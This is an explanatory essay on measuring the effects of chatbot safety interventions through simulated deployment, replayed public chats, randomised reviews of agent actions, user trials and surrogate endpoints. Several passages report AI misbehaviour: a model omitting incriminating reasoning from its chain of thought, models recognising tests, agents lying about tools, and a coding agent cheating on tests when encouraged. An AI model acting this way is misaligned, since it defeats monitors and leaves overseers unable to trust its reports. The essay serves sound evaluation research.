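In the first ratio, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. In the second, only the prefixes differ. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a mismatch between their software for generating replies and the live product's, and they have since fixed the mismatch. An environment error matters less for the causal comparison if it affects both models equally, but a faulty search tool is unlikely to do that if one model relies on searching more than the other.

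Models can often recognise a test and may behave better during one, but this likely source of error turned out to be small in simulated conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

Rare behaviours remain difficult to measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no example of a behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate. Behaviours well above the limit are still hard to compare between models. By the formula in the previous section, a test would need about 940,000 replies from each model to detect a fall in unsafe self-harm replies from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000.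 Stratified sampling, which Williams and colleagues propose for rare failures, could reduce that number.

Agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, are harder to replay. They may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites, and an untested model could do real damage by repeating them on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. An AI judge comparing simulated and real runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the simulator lacked these resources, the figure was only 11.6%.

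OpenAI has since used such a simulation to support a release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Williams and colleagues' graders read the chain of thought to detect dishonesty. If the graders in the Astra simulation did too, they may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, which could explain part of the drop in flags.

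### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its contributors got free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had three newer models respond to 100,000 conversation prefixes from WildChat. The resulting misbehavior rates differed from those in real traffic by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

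*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the average error was 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-heavy work in which these behaviours tend to occur.

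These errors are larger than the effects of many safety interventions. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.44, researchers cannot tell from the new model's rate alone whether an intervention has halved the rate of an undesired behaviour. Running both the old and the new model on WildChat helps, since some of the error will affect both. Public prefixes also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used them to rank 15 models from four companies. Their ranking almost matched one based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating conversations that provoke misbehaviour, for the 11 models that appeared in both. However, the judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

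### Changing a single step

Some interventions act only at particular moments, such as when a person or a second model reviews an agent's action before it takes effect. Ordinary logs are poor evidence of whether this helps, because people tend to step in when an agent already seems to be in trouble, which confounds comparisons between cases with and without intervention.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, solve this by randomising within each run. Each time the agent proposes an action, a random draw determines whether a reviewer checks it or the agent goes ahead. The agent then continues, and the investigators record whether it completes the task. Unlike deployment simulation, this method shows what happens after the next step.

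Suppose a customer-service agent wants to cancel an order. Sawarni and colleagues distinguish three estimands:

- the effect of reviewing this cancellation if coin tosses go on deciding about later actions
- the effect of reviewing it if nobody reviews any later action
- the gain from a rule of reviewing every cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing anything

The answers can differ because a later review may catch the same mistake. When a coin toss decides whether a cancellation is reviewed, the simplest estimate of the first effect is the success rate after reviewed cancellations minus the rate after unreviewed ones. Sawarni and colleagues make this estimate more precise with a statistical model that predicts success. A poor model does not bias the result, because they know the probability of a review. To estimate the other two effects, they also have to assume how the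 effect of a review depends on the agent's situation. All three estimates assume that one run does not affect another, which might be false if several agents worked on the same files.

They checked these assumptions on simulated customer-service tasks. They estimated the gain from nine review rules using 2,280 randomised runs of a small model, GPT-5 nano, and then ran each rule directly 456 times. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine rules, with overlapping confidence intervals. A company could therefore use one randomised experiment to compare many rules before choosing one.

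The main finding is that the effect of review depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation actions raised its score by 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that category, reviewing its use of the tool that constructs timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. The timestamp result needs confirmation because Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups of actions without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews did nothing, we would expect two or three of the intervals to exclude zero.

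Another experiment randomised an attack instead of a safeguard. After a coding agent failed a set of tests, it received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to cheat. The encouragement raised the rate of rule violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth. The uncertainty intervals overlap, but the pattern suggests monitoring matters most when an agent is running out of attempts. All of these experiments used relatively small models on standard benchmarks, and a language model simulated the customers.

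In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed single messages in conversations about mental health. They had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user, such as someone with mania who wants approval for a risky plan, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. An AI judge scored how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. In about 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 and created two versions of what followed.

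In one experiment, researchers rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer and had the chatbot answer again. They also regenerated the reply to the original message, because they had selected replies for their high scores, and a second attempt at such a reply tends to score lower even if nothing has changed. The calmer message produced much less concerning replies.

The other experiment is closer to a safety intervention. The investigators replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let both versions of the conversation continue. Over the next five replies, the version with the safer reply scored an average of 0.41 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading. The effect is small, but it suggests that a filter that corrects one bad reply could also improve later ones.

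The estimate applies to conversations that had already gone wrong, with simulated users told to provoke unsafe replies. Clinicians found most of these users' messages plausible, but that doesn't show real people would respond the same way to a safer reply. A real user might calm down, which would make the effect larger, or leave for another chatbot. Clinicians also rated how concerning the replies were. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the judge's (0.49), although the correlation between two clinicians' ratings was slightly lower.

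### What the user does next

Deployment simulation stops after one reply, and the experiments that continue past it use simulated users. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts of how often models misbehave, but these experiments could not show how real people adapt to a new model.

For example, suppose the old model complies with 20% of requests for help with a scam and the new model with 10%. Replaying old requests would show that the new model halves the failure rate. If every scammer asks twice and each attempt is independent, the share who get help falls from 36% to 19%. But if scammers respond to the stricter model by asking four times, 34% of them still get help, almost as many as with the old model.

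Users can also adapt gradually. Someone who finds a new model warmer may confide in it more often, and after a month their conversations will look different from those in the old model's logs. Williams and colleagues could measure such shifts only after the release, when they had prefixes from the new model's own traffic. Even then, they measured only replies. In GPT-5.4's traffic, 32 in 100,000 replies encouraged emotional reliance, but we cannot tell from this rate how many users became dependent on the chatbot or saw less of their friends.

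## Randomised trials with users

Randomised trials with real users can show what people do after a safer reply and how they fare over the following days or weeks. That is long enough to see whether they take breaks, look for help or feel lonelier, but usually too short to count the rarest harms.

### Who actually meets the safeguard

Many users who are assigned a safeguard never come across it. Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a break reminder that appears after an hour of chatting, and 40% of them chat for that long at least once. A month later everyone fills in a questionnaire that scores dependence on the chatbot. In this invented example, the average scores are:

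| | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Users who chat for over an hour (40%) | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Other users (60%) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| All users | 2.40 | 2.38 |

The intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the groups as assigned, is a drop of 0.02 points. A company deciding whether to turn on the reminder for everyone needs this number, because most users still won't see the reminder.

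A designer working on the reminder's wording would rather know how much it helps the people who see it. If it acts only by being seen, the other 60% add nothing to the difference between the groups:

0.02 = 0.40 × (effect on those who see it) + 0.60 × 0

The effect on users who see the reminder, called the complier average causal effect, is therefore 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05. If some control users also see the reminder, perhaps on a second account, the divisor is the difference between the shares of the two groups who see it. For example, if 40% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group see it, the divisor is 0.30.

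Only heavy users see the reminder, and they were more dependent to begin with, so simply comparing people who saw it with people who didn't is no substitute for the division. In the example, those who saw it score 0.95 points higher, which would wrongly make the reminder appear to make people much more dependent.

The division assumes that the reminder has no effect on people who never see it, but some users may learn to stop after 55 minutes to avoid it. If the 60% who don't see the reminder improve by 0.01 points, they account for 0.006 of the 0.02, and the effect on the others is only 0.035. Dividing by 0.40 also makes the confidence interval two and a half times as wide, so it doesn't make up for a trial that was too small. A better remedy is to record when the reminder would first have appeared to each control user, and compare only users who reached that point.

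*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to use intention-to-treat as the main analysis and the complier effect as a check. That order makes sense because the intention-to-treat estimate requires fewer assumptions.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The most widely reported trial of how a chatbot affects its users comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal), making nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence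 on AI and problematic use of AI.

They detected no significant effect of mode or conversation type on any of the four outcomes, but both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. So a company could have seen a change in its conversation logs, including in what users wrote, without any detectable change in how those users were doing a few weeks later.

The trial could have missed modest effects. With about 327 people per mode, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two modes. Adjusting for participants' starting scores would lower the detectable difference to about 0.13 if starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.8. Smaller differences can still matter at the extremes. If scores follow a bell curve and the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations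 above the old average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter.

Fang and colleagues' other main finding is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. The trial did not randomise how much people used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more, or a bad month may have increased both loneliness and use. The March 2025 version of the paper adjusts for each participant's score at the start. This largely accounts for people who were already lonely, as far as a questionnaire can measure loneliness, but not for events during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week.

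That version also put more emphasis on participants being less lonely at the end, especially after using the engaging voice. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The randomisation did not establish that voice chatbots relieve loneliness or that heavy use causes it.

Causation between loneliness and chatbot use may well run in both directions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonelier people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use may in turn have made them lonelier. Following people over time helps show which came first, but it doesn't remove the confounding. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomise something that changes how much people use a chatbot,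 such as a daily limit.

OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), acknowledges several limits of the trial. Participants had to use assigned voices and discuss assigned topics, 28 days may be too short for changes in well-being, and the outcomes were mainly self-reported. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

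Other trials show why a control group matters. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over a semester both among students who used an AI well-being tool and among those in the control group. It fell more among the tool's users, and only that difference was evidence of an effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatting with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with playing word games for the same amount of time. The investigators found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, although people in the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.

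### Chatbots for toxic Reddit users

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a field trial on the discussion site Reddit, tested a use of AI to prevent harm to other people. The trial measured users' later behaviour rather than what they were willing to report in a questionnaire. The investigators invited users to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online if moderators in one of seven communities had removed a comment of theirs and a classifier had also rated it as toxic. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they randomised 893 people who had accepted the invitation. The control group never heard from a chatbot.

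Randomising after consent was important because people who agree to discuss their behaviour are probably readier to change than people who ignore the invitation, so comparing the two would have overstated the chatbot's effect. The control group also accounts for any improvement people make after a comment is removed, even without further help.

The trial had two waves. In the first, the chatbots asked about the removed comment, and some told stories or explained the community's norms. Many users found the chatbots condescending. For the second wave, the investigators recruited new participants and had the chatbots begin with a broader question, either about productive conversations or about something the user was not proud of having done online. The share of conversations containing some self-reflection rose from 12% in the first wave to 34% in the second, and the share with hostility fell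 from 29% to 11%. Some users in the second wave thanked the chatbot or promised to be less toxic.

Foote and colleagues found no significant difference in behaviour between the chatbot groups and the control group on any measure, even after pooling the different chatbots. Over the four weeks after the comment's removal, they measured the average toxicity of users' comments, the proportion that were toxic, how much users posted and whether moderators removed anything else. In the second wave, they also checked whether Reddit had suspended the account.

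A team judging the chatbots only by their transcripts would have recorded a clear success in the second wave. Part of that success may have come from a change in who took part, since 20% of invited users agreed in the first wave but only 9% agreed after the invitation became less specific. Foote and colleagues suggest that people who had good conversations rarely posted toxic comments anyway, which left little to improve. Users with a more toxic history did have more hostile conversations, which supports this explanation. Each wave split 400 to 500 people among three or four groups, so a small benefit could also have gone undetected.

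### Search advertisements for suicide prevention

A randomised trial can fail to answer the main question. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, placed advertisements above the results of searches related to suicide. The advertisements resemble the crisis messages in chatbots, although the trial did not involve an AI product.

The first of Onie and colleagues' two studies was not randomised. Over 16 days in 2019, Google showed an advertisement for the American suicide hotline 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls followed. Onie and colleagues compared these rates with averages for advertisements in all industries and concluded that the campaign performed well. But people searching for a way to end their lives differ from the usual audience for advertisements. Google also shows its own hotline banner for many such searches,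 so some callers might have found the number anyway. To estimate how many calls the advertisement caused, the investigators would have had to withhold it from a random share of searches.

The second study, in Australia in 2022, did randomise, but only what people saw after clicking. Half were meant to reach a general website with personal stories, calming activities and links to support services, and the other half a version tailored to their age. The outcome was engagement, defined as clicking a "get help" button, downloading a file, following a link to call a service or staying for more than two minutes. For searches that did not mention suicide explicitly, such as "feeling so alone", 23.9% of clicks on the general version led to engagement, compared with 20.2% on the tailored one. There was no significant difference for the other searches.

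Even this modest result is doubtful. For searches that did not explicitly mention suicide, the published counts are 2,440 clicks for the general version and 3,093 for the tailored one. A random 50/50 split would almost never be that uneven, so something other than chance probably influenced who saw which page. Companies that run A/B tests treat such a mismatch as a sign that the randomisation has failed.

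The more basic problem is that Onie and colleagues measured engagement, not suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and someone can spend two minutes on a website without getting any help. They also registered the trial only afterwards, and the journal's editor cautioned readers that late registration doesn't prevent investigators from changing their outcomes in retrospect. A follow-up, Onie's *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (2024), again measured engagement and did not randomise.

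### Few trials of chatbot safeguards

Few researchers, if any, have published a trial that randomises a safeguard in a chatbot and then follows its users. Most recent trials test the chatbot itself as a treatment. For example, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found that one session with a specialised chatbot had reduced distress more after seven days than filling in assessments alone, and an exploratory follow-up suggested a smaller benefit after a month. Such trials show that researchers can recruit distressed people, randomise them and measure how they feel, but not whether a filter, a reminder or a referral protects anyone. Companies can randomise safeguards, as OpenAI has randomised versions of GPT-4o, but they seldom publish the results.

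Crisis referrals are an obvious candidate for a randomised trial. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. Every chatbot recommended outside help when the simulated user revealed suicidal thoughts, and the user then refused up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

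The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash seldom asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. It is unclear which behaviour is better. Of the replies urging outside help, only 2% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues point out that earlier programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour, and they call for experimental evidence.

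Uncertainty of this kind makes a trial easier to justify. Withholding the first referral from suicidal users would be hard to defend, and since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to give one. But a company could show everyone the crisis line and randomise only how the chatbot responds when a user refuses to contact it. The chatbot would repeat the referral to one group and ask the other what is stopping them. If 5% of users in the first group went on to contact a crisis service within a week, the trial would need about 8,200 people per group to detect a rise to 6% in the second. Far more ChatGPT users than that show signs of suicidal planning in any week, so ChatGPT would have enough users for the trial. It would be harder to find out who contacted a crisis service, since the company may see that a user tapped a button but not whether they called.

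### Problems specific to AI trials

The May 2026 guidelines mainly concern trials of whether access to AI improves people's performance, but several of the threats they list apply equally to trials of safeguards. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better.

One threat is that the model changes during the trial. Foote and colleagues started with GPT-3.5 and switched to GPT-4 when it became available to them. The switch probably did little to bias the comparison, because their control group didn't talk to a chatbot and they adjusted for the model in the analysis. But the estimate averages over two models, both of which were obsolete by the time the results appeared in January 2026. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, but participants in a safety trial then miss later safety improvements. If the safeguard can be separated from the model, as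 a break reminder can, it may be better to update both groups' models on the same day.

Control participants may use AI on their own. If 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use a chatbot, the measured effect of chatbot access is only 60% of the effect on people whose use depends on their assignment. The guidelines suggest activity logs or browser extensions to track what participants actually use. In a trial of a safeguard, the bigger concern is that treatment participants can take a refused request to another company's chatbot. Participants may also influence each other, which calls for different designs.

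Uneven compliance is especially dangerous when a safeguard annoys the people it is meant to protect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users in each group are highly dependent and score 4, while the rest score 2, for an average of 2.2. The safeguard does not change anyone's dependence, but it drives away half of the highly dependent users. If the company surveys only the users who remain, the average in the treatment group is about 2.11. This false improvement of 0.09 is more than four times the real intention-to-treat effect in the break reminder example. Investigators have to keep following people who leave to avoid this error.

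Under the guidelines, the two groups' interfaces should also differ only in the feature under study. In a trial of a break reminder, for example, researchers could interrupt control users with an equally noticeable but neutral message, to test whether the advice has any effect beyond that of the interruption.

The guidelines' recommendation on false positives fits safety trials less well. For new claims about AI's effects, it replaces the usual 5% threshold with 0.5%, although it allows less strict thresholds for large preregistered trials. With 80% power, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants. It reduces the risk of claiming too early that a safeguard works, but investigators who also applied it to signs of harm would react more slowly, and a company might reasonably want to stop a trial on weaker evidence.

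### Whether volunteers resemble people at risk

A trial estimates the effect on the people in it, and those at greatest risk may be the least likely to join. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. On Reddit, only 12% of invited users took part. The Australian search-advertisement study excluded minors and anyone whose age Google could not infer.

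Suppose a safeguard lowers the dependence score by 0.5 points for the most dependent 4% of users and does nothing for the others. The average effect across all users is 0.02 points. If the most dependent users are a quarter as likely to volunteer as other users, they make up about 1% of the trial, and the average effect there is 0.005 points. The trial would then need about 15 times as many participants as one with a representative sample to detect the effect. Researchers can give underrepresented groups more weight in the analysis, but this works only if enough people from those groups volunteer and the safeguard affects them as it would affect the group members who didn't.

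Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent little time chatting, so the trial probably reached few heavy users of companion chatbots. For comparison, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI, found that half had been on it for more than a year. Only 237 of the respondents shared their chat histories. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for differences between those who shared and those who didn't, which is necessary because people with troubling conversations have an obvious reason to keep them private.

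One answer is to recruit people who are already struggling. CHEO Research (2026), from a Canadian children's hospital, describes a three-week trial of a limit on social media use, similar to the limits that AI companies could set. The investigators recruited people aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of anxiety or depression and asked half of them to cut their use to about an hour a day. They tracked use on participants' phones and measured loneliness before and after. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* explains that earlier trials had often enrolled people who weren't distressed and had little room to become less lonely. In this group, the limit reduced loneliness. The result applies to distressed young people who were willing to cut their use, and may not hold if a company imposed the limit on everyone.

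Companies can avoid relying on volunteers by randomising a safeguard across all their users, as they do in ordinary A/B tests. The trial then includes the most dependent users, even those who would not have signed up. But the company can observe only what users do in its product. If it wants to know how lonely they are, it has to ask them, and only some will answer.

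## Surrogate endpoints: predicting delayed harm from early signals

Investigators who can't wait a year for data on dependence or self-harm can measure a surrogate endpoint instead. Cancer researchers often use tumour size in place of survival, and AI companies use the share of undesired replies in place of harm to users.

Surrogate endpoints can make trials smaller and shorter, as an invented example shows. An update cuts bad replies in crisis conversations from 10% to 3%. In past data, 2% of users came to harm within a year of a bad reply and 1% within a year of a good one. The predicted rate of harm is therefore 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.10% with the old model and 0.03 × 2% + 0.97 × 1% = 1.03% with the new one. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial needs about 190 users per arm to detect the fall in bad replies, but about 340,000 per arm and a year of follow-up to detect the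 fall in harm. The company can use the smaller trial to estimate the effect on harm only if the past link between replies and harm still holds for the new model.

### Prentice's condition and the surrogate index

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can replace the outcome: once we know the surrogate, the late outcome must no longer depend on the treatment. Let *W* be 1 for people who get the intervention and 0 for the rest, *S* the surrogate, *X* what investigators knew about each person beforehand and *Y* the late outcome. The condition is

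P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W* = 1) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W* = 0)

In the example, two users with the same history who both got a good reply must face the same risk of harm, whichever model wrote the reply. This condition is much stricter than correlation, because bad replies could predict harm very well and still not meet it.

A single measurement rarely carries the whole effect of an intervention. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measurements into one prediction. They use two datasets. The trial records *W*, *S* and *X*, but it ends too early to observe *Y*. The past data contain *S*, *X* and *Y*, but not who got the treatment. The method has three steps:

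1. Use the past data to fit *h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], the average late outcome among people with surrogate values *s* and characteristics *x*.
2. Calculate *h* for each person in the trial.
3. Subtract the average of *h* in the control arm from its average in the treatment arm.

If *h* is linear, this amounts to multiplying the intervention's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's coefficient in the past data and adding up the results. The answer equals the average treatment effect on the late outcome under three assumptions:

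- **No confounding in the trial.** Randomisation takes care of this.
- **Full mediation.** The intervention affects the late outcome only through the surrogates, and nothing unrecorded influences both the surrogates and the outcome. Together these guarantee Prentice's condition.
- **Comparability.** People with the same surrogate values and characteristics have the same average outcome in the past data as in the trial.

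Athey and colleagues prove that these two datasets cannot be used to test the assumptions, because they never record the treatment and the late outcome for the same person. In the example, with 10,000 users per arm, the index predicts 110 cases of harm with the old model and 103 with the new one, or 213 in total. If we drop only the full mediation assumption, the data still imply 213 cases but not how they divide between the arms, so the update could have prevented or caused as many as 213 cases.

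The error from incomplete mediation has a formula. Let *d*(*S*, *X*) be the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people with the same surrogate values and characteristics. Let *ρ* be the share of such people who were in the treatment arm. In a trial that splits its users in half at random,

true effect − predicted effect = average of *d*(*S*, *X*) × 4*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)

The second factor is close to 1 when the surrogates are poor predictors of which arm a user was in. Here it averages 0.98 because most users get a good reply from either model, so almost all of the effect that bypasses the surrogates becomes error.

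### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the new model avoids bad replies by being more guarded. Some users feel dismissed and leave, and losing the model's support adds 0.10 percentage points to the rate of harm. The true rate is then 1.13%, higher than the 1.10% under the old model. The update increased harm even though it cut bad replies by 70% and bad replies predict harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

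The best-known medical precedent is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. CAST randomised patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the surrogate had improved in every participant. In results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythm disturbances, which the count of extra beats did not show.

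A second surrogate can sometimes prevent such a mistake. Suppose that in the past data the risk of harm was 0.9%, plus 1 percentage point after a bad reply and 2 points if the user left, and that 5% of users left whatever the reply. These numbers give the same 2% and 1% as before. If the update doubles the share who leave to 10%, the linear index predicts a change of

1 × (−0.07) + 2 × 0.05 = +0.03 percentage points

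This is the correct answer. The difficulty is that the company has to know what happened to past users after they left.

Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem in advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well if all past advertisements were informative, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Also measuring how long people stay on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

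The index can also be wrong even if there is no side effect. Suppose replies don't affect harm, and bad replies predict it only because models handle the most desperate users worst. The index still predicts a fall to 1.03%, but the rate of harm stays at 1.10%. Prentice's condition fails because the new model gives bad replies only in the hardest conversations, so users who get one from it are at higher risk than users who got one from the old model. Randomising the update cannot solve this, because it randomises only which model a user gets, not whether she gets a bad reply.

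*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how confounding between a surrogate and the long-term outcome could reverse the sign of an estimated effect at a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscription. A change might greatly increase viewing among people who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling. Total viewing would then rise while the number of subscribers fell. A chatbot update that delights contented users but puts off a few distressed ones would pose the same problem. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for cases with unobserved confounding, but it requires its own assumptions.

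### How well surrogates have predicted late effects

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s whose long-term result they already knew. They treated the randomised trial in Riverside as if it had ended early and fitted the index on 13,725 people from three other places. In the full data, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

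| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect, while an estimate that assumed the early effect would last was nearly twice as large. But with only one quarter of data, the index missed more than 80% of the effect. Nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without the nine-year results. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of surrogates that researchers have checked against completed long trials.

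Netflix has tested a surrogate on far more experiments. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data to predict results after 63 days for 1,098 versions of the company's recommendation algorithms. They report that the conclusions at 14 and 63 days agreed about 95% of the time. Using the index would never have led Netflix to launch a version that turned out to be significantly worse.

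The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so a rule that never found an effect would have agreed with the results 79% of the time. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, 7.5 points more than the two-month results, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases. The true agreement is therefore probably closer to 92%. The index identified 65% of the versions that were significantly better after two months, and 79% of its positive results were correct. Predicting this outcome was also easier than predicting harm, because the outcome was a daily average over all 63 days, and the 14 days used for the prediction made up 22% of it.

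A 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements listeners heard. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers compared the experiment's results with estimates from non-randomised data. They made these estimates with several established methods, including detailed controls and comparisons of the same listeners over time. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The surrogate index also learns from past non-randomised data, so it could suffer from the same bias.

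Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities pooled what the industry knows about predicting long-term effects. The participants largely agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. Many doubted that past user data could ever be free of confounding and preferred to learn the link between surrogate and long-term outcome from earlier experiments.

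This reassuring record on engagement may well not carry over to harm. One reason is that the reversals the experts knew of came mostly from a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality, which many safety interventions resemble. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into searching, then gradually came back less often. Facebook also saw a reversal when it weakened some of its quality filters for a random group of users. In all three cases, early engagement was higher with the worse version, so a company that relied on it would have chosen that version.

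Serious harm also has no obvious early signal. The workshop's participants warned that the simplest surrogate can work poorly for rare, one-time events such as travel bookings, and suicide attempts are much rarer than bookings. Companies also stop experiments that are clearly going badly, so they have few long-term records of harmful changes, the kind a safety team would most want to learn from.

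### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many experiments can try to avoid confounding by comparing their early and late effects. If experiments that raised the surrogate also tended to improve the late outcome, this suggests a causal link. But Sigerson and colleagues explain that plotting one set of estimates against the other can still mislead, because both estimates come from the same users and so their errors are correlated. For example, if one arm of an experiment happens to contain more people with plenty of free time, they will raise both the early and the late measurement in that arm, even if the change being tested does nothing.

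Suppose the surrogate's true effect on the outcome is *β*, while among ordinary users the two are correlated with a slope of *b*. If *V* is the variance of the experiments' true effects on the surrogate and *E* the variance of the chance errors in estimating them, a regression across many experiments gives

estimated link = (*βV* + *bE*) / (*V* + *E*)

This estimate is a weighted average of the causal effect and the confounded correlation. For example, suppose that an extra hour a week with a chatbot lowers well-being by 0.2 points, but people who spend an extra hour score 0.5 points higher because they have more free time. If the true effects and the errors have the same variance, the estimate is +0.15, which has the wrong sign. Running more experiments of the same size makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Experiments with a hundred times as many users would reduce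 the error variance a hundredfold and bring the estimate to −0.19.

Bibaut and colleagues remove the bias by randomly splitting the users in each experiment into two groups. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the estimated effects on the surrogate in each group, and *Y*₂ the estimated effect on the late outcome in the second. Their estimate is the sum of *S*₁*Y*₂ over all experiments, divided by the sum of *S*₁*S*₂. The two numbers in each product come from different users, so their chance errors are independent and average out.

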